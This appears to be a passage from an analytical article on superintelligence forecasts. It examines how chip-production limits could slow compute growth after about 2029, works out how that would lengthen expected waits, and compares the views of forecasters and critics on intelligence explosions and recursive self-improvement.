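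The article attributes the slowdown to limits on chip production. AI already uses about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, so its share can double only once more. New factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. From 2029, ASML might support only 20% annual growth in chip production. With chips also improving 30% a year, compute would grow by about half each year.

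Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. If the research workforce also stopped growing quickly, the same progress would take five to seven years. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, a tenfold increase that few companies can repeat. Five to seven years corresponds to effective compute growing 2- to 2.7-fold a year, slightly below the slower rate in the worked example.

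If growth slows, the expected wait for superintelligence could lengthen as years pass without it. If a forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude, and growth slows after three years, as before, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 11 percentage points a year at first and 4.5 points a year afterwards. The median wait is 6.9 years at the start. If three years and more than three orders of magnitude of growth go by without superintelligence, the median remaining wait rises to 7.6 years. Without a slowdown, it would have fallen from 4.6 years to 3.1 over the same period.

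#### Weak points

The argument holds only if discoveries follow the *growth* of inputs. Discoveries might depend more on how much research people do each year, which will probably be higher after the slowdown than at any time before it. Laboratories in 2032 would have far more chips than now, even if they were adding them slowly. If progress depends more on a new learning algorithm than on another hundredfold increase in compute, a large, steady research effort could find that algorithm in 2035 as easily as in 2028.

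AI progress may also keep its pace for some time after compute growth slows. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth drops sharply by 2029, AI progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to learn how to use the chips they already have. If the bend in the worked example comes two years later, the six-order threshold is reached in 6.4 years instead of 9.2.

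The length of any delay also depends on how much AI is earning. If AI falls just short in 2029 while earning trillions of dollars, 80,000 Hours thinks companies could overcome some of the bottlenecks. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on new plant and equipment over five years, and electricity is a small enough part of the cost of running AI that companies could pay two or three times as much for it. Companies would not spend like this on a disappointing product, so Nesov's warning that falling short could mean a wait of decades applies much more to that case.

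The article's odds suggest a fairly mild version of the argument. It gives a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects in the next few years, 30% for the period from then until 2036, and 30% for everything else, though the author says these figures can shift by 25 points from day to day. If the fast scenario ends in 2029, the chance of such AI arriving falls from about 12 percentage points a year to 5. But if it hasn't arrived by then, the same figures still give a 50% chance that it will within the next six years.

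### Where forecasters stand in late 2026

Forecasters attach their dates to different events, so the dates aren't directly comparable:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
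| 80,000 Hours | AI with transformative effects | 40% in the next few years, 70% before 2036 |
| Naam | Sudden explosion to superintelligence | No sign of it soon, no date |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind most recently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. His main reason is progress in mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. He thinks AI research suits them even better, because an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, which it can test, whereas mathematicians want to understand why a result is true.

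By this reasoning, a later slowdown in the inputs matters much less. In a July 2025 interview on the Limitless podcast, titled *Dwarkesh Patel*, he had said that by 2028 or 2030 there would be too little energy to sustain fourfold yearly growth. If AI takes over AI research before then, the slowdown will come too late to prevent the acceleration he expects.

Cindy Wu objected that choosing a good measure of progress is most of the work, and that Patel had taken such a measure for granted. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers already have good measures, such as prediction error on unseen text or how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for one purpose tend to spread to others, as the Transformer did after it was invented for translation. The second answer is stronger, because prediction error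 missed about half of recent progress in open-weight models, so an AI that optimised it could still neglect much of what makes models useful.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a software-only explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says there isn't enough evidence that AI could keep improving itself for many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as slow learning will then disappear fairly quickly.

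On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Erdil defended a wait of about 30 years for the full automation of remote work. His current median of 2040 is about 15 years earlier, if he means roughly the same thing by full automation. His current numbers also partly fit the idea that the chance is concentrated in the next few years. If an explosion would bring full automation with it, a 20% chance of one within three years is nearly 7 percentage points a year, while the remaining 30 points up to 2040 are spread at fewer than 3 a year. At 10%, the bottom of his range, the two rates are about the same.

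Economists have similar doubts, based on spending data. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Ramez Naam also thinks AI's self-improvement loop is far too weak to cause an explosion, though he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, is agnostic about an explosion in 2027 but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. Someone can therefore reject the explosion and still expect something close to superintelligence within 15 years.

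The philosopher Dan Williams is sympathetic to sceptics of imminent superintelligence and starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues that the best objections show, at most, that believers are wrong about speed and scale, and he knows of no decisive argument against them. He also reports that some cautious forecasts have done badly. In 2022, a group of forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

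### Impossible, later or unsupported

People who raise the S-curve objection may mean that superintelligence is impossible, that it will come later, or that nobody has good grounds for a particular date, but they often treat these as a single conclusion.

To show that superintelligence is impossible, an objector needs to identify a ceiling that no later method could raise. Benthall attempts this for self-modifying software, and Hartmann comes close by proposing a limit near present human knowledge. Erdil, Naam and Williams don't claim that superintelligence is impossible. Slower growth in compute or text can't establish impossibility, because a shortage of an input doesn't show what a better method could do with the same amount.

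A slowdown in input growth delays superintelligence only if it starts before inputs reach the level superintelligence requires. Whitfill and colleagues make a reasonable case for such a delay if AI must handle month-long tasks reliably and contributes little to its own improvement. The case is much weaker if AI can automate its own research after inputs grow by another two or three orders of magnitude, since the laboratories may get that far before their budgets stop growing.

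The objection that requires the least evidence is that a forecast date is unsupported. An objector only has to point out that the forecast depends on a threshold nobody has measured, or on a parameter that can move the date by two decades. But this objection applies equally to late dates. A forecaster who says 2050 has also assumed a threshold, and has usually assumed that no new method will arrive before then.
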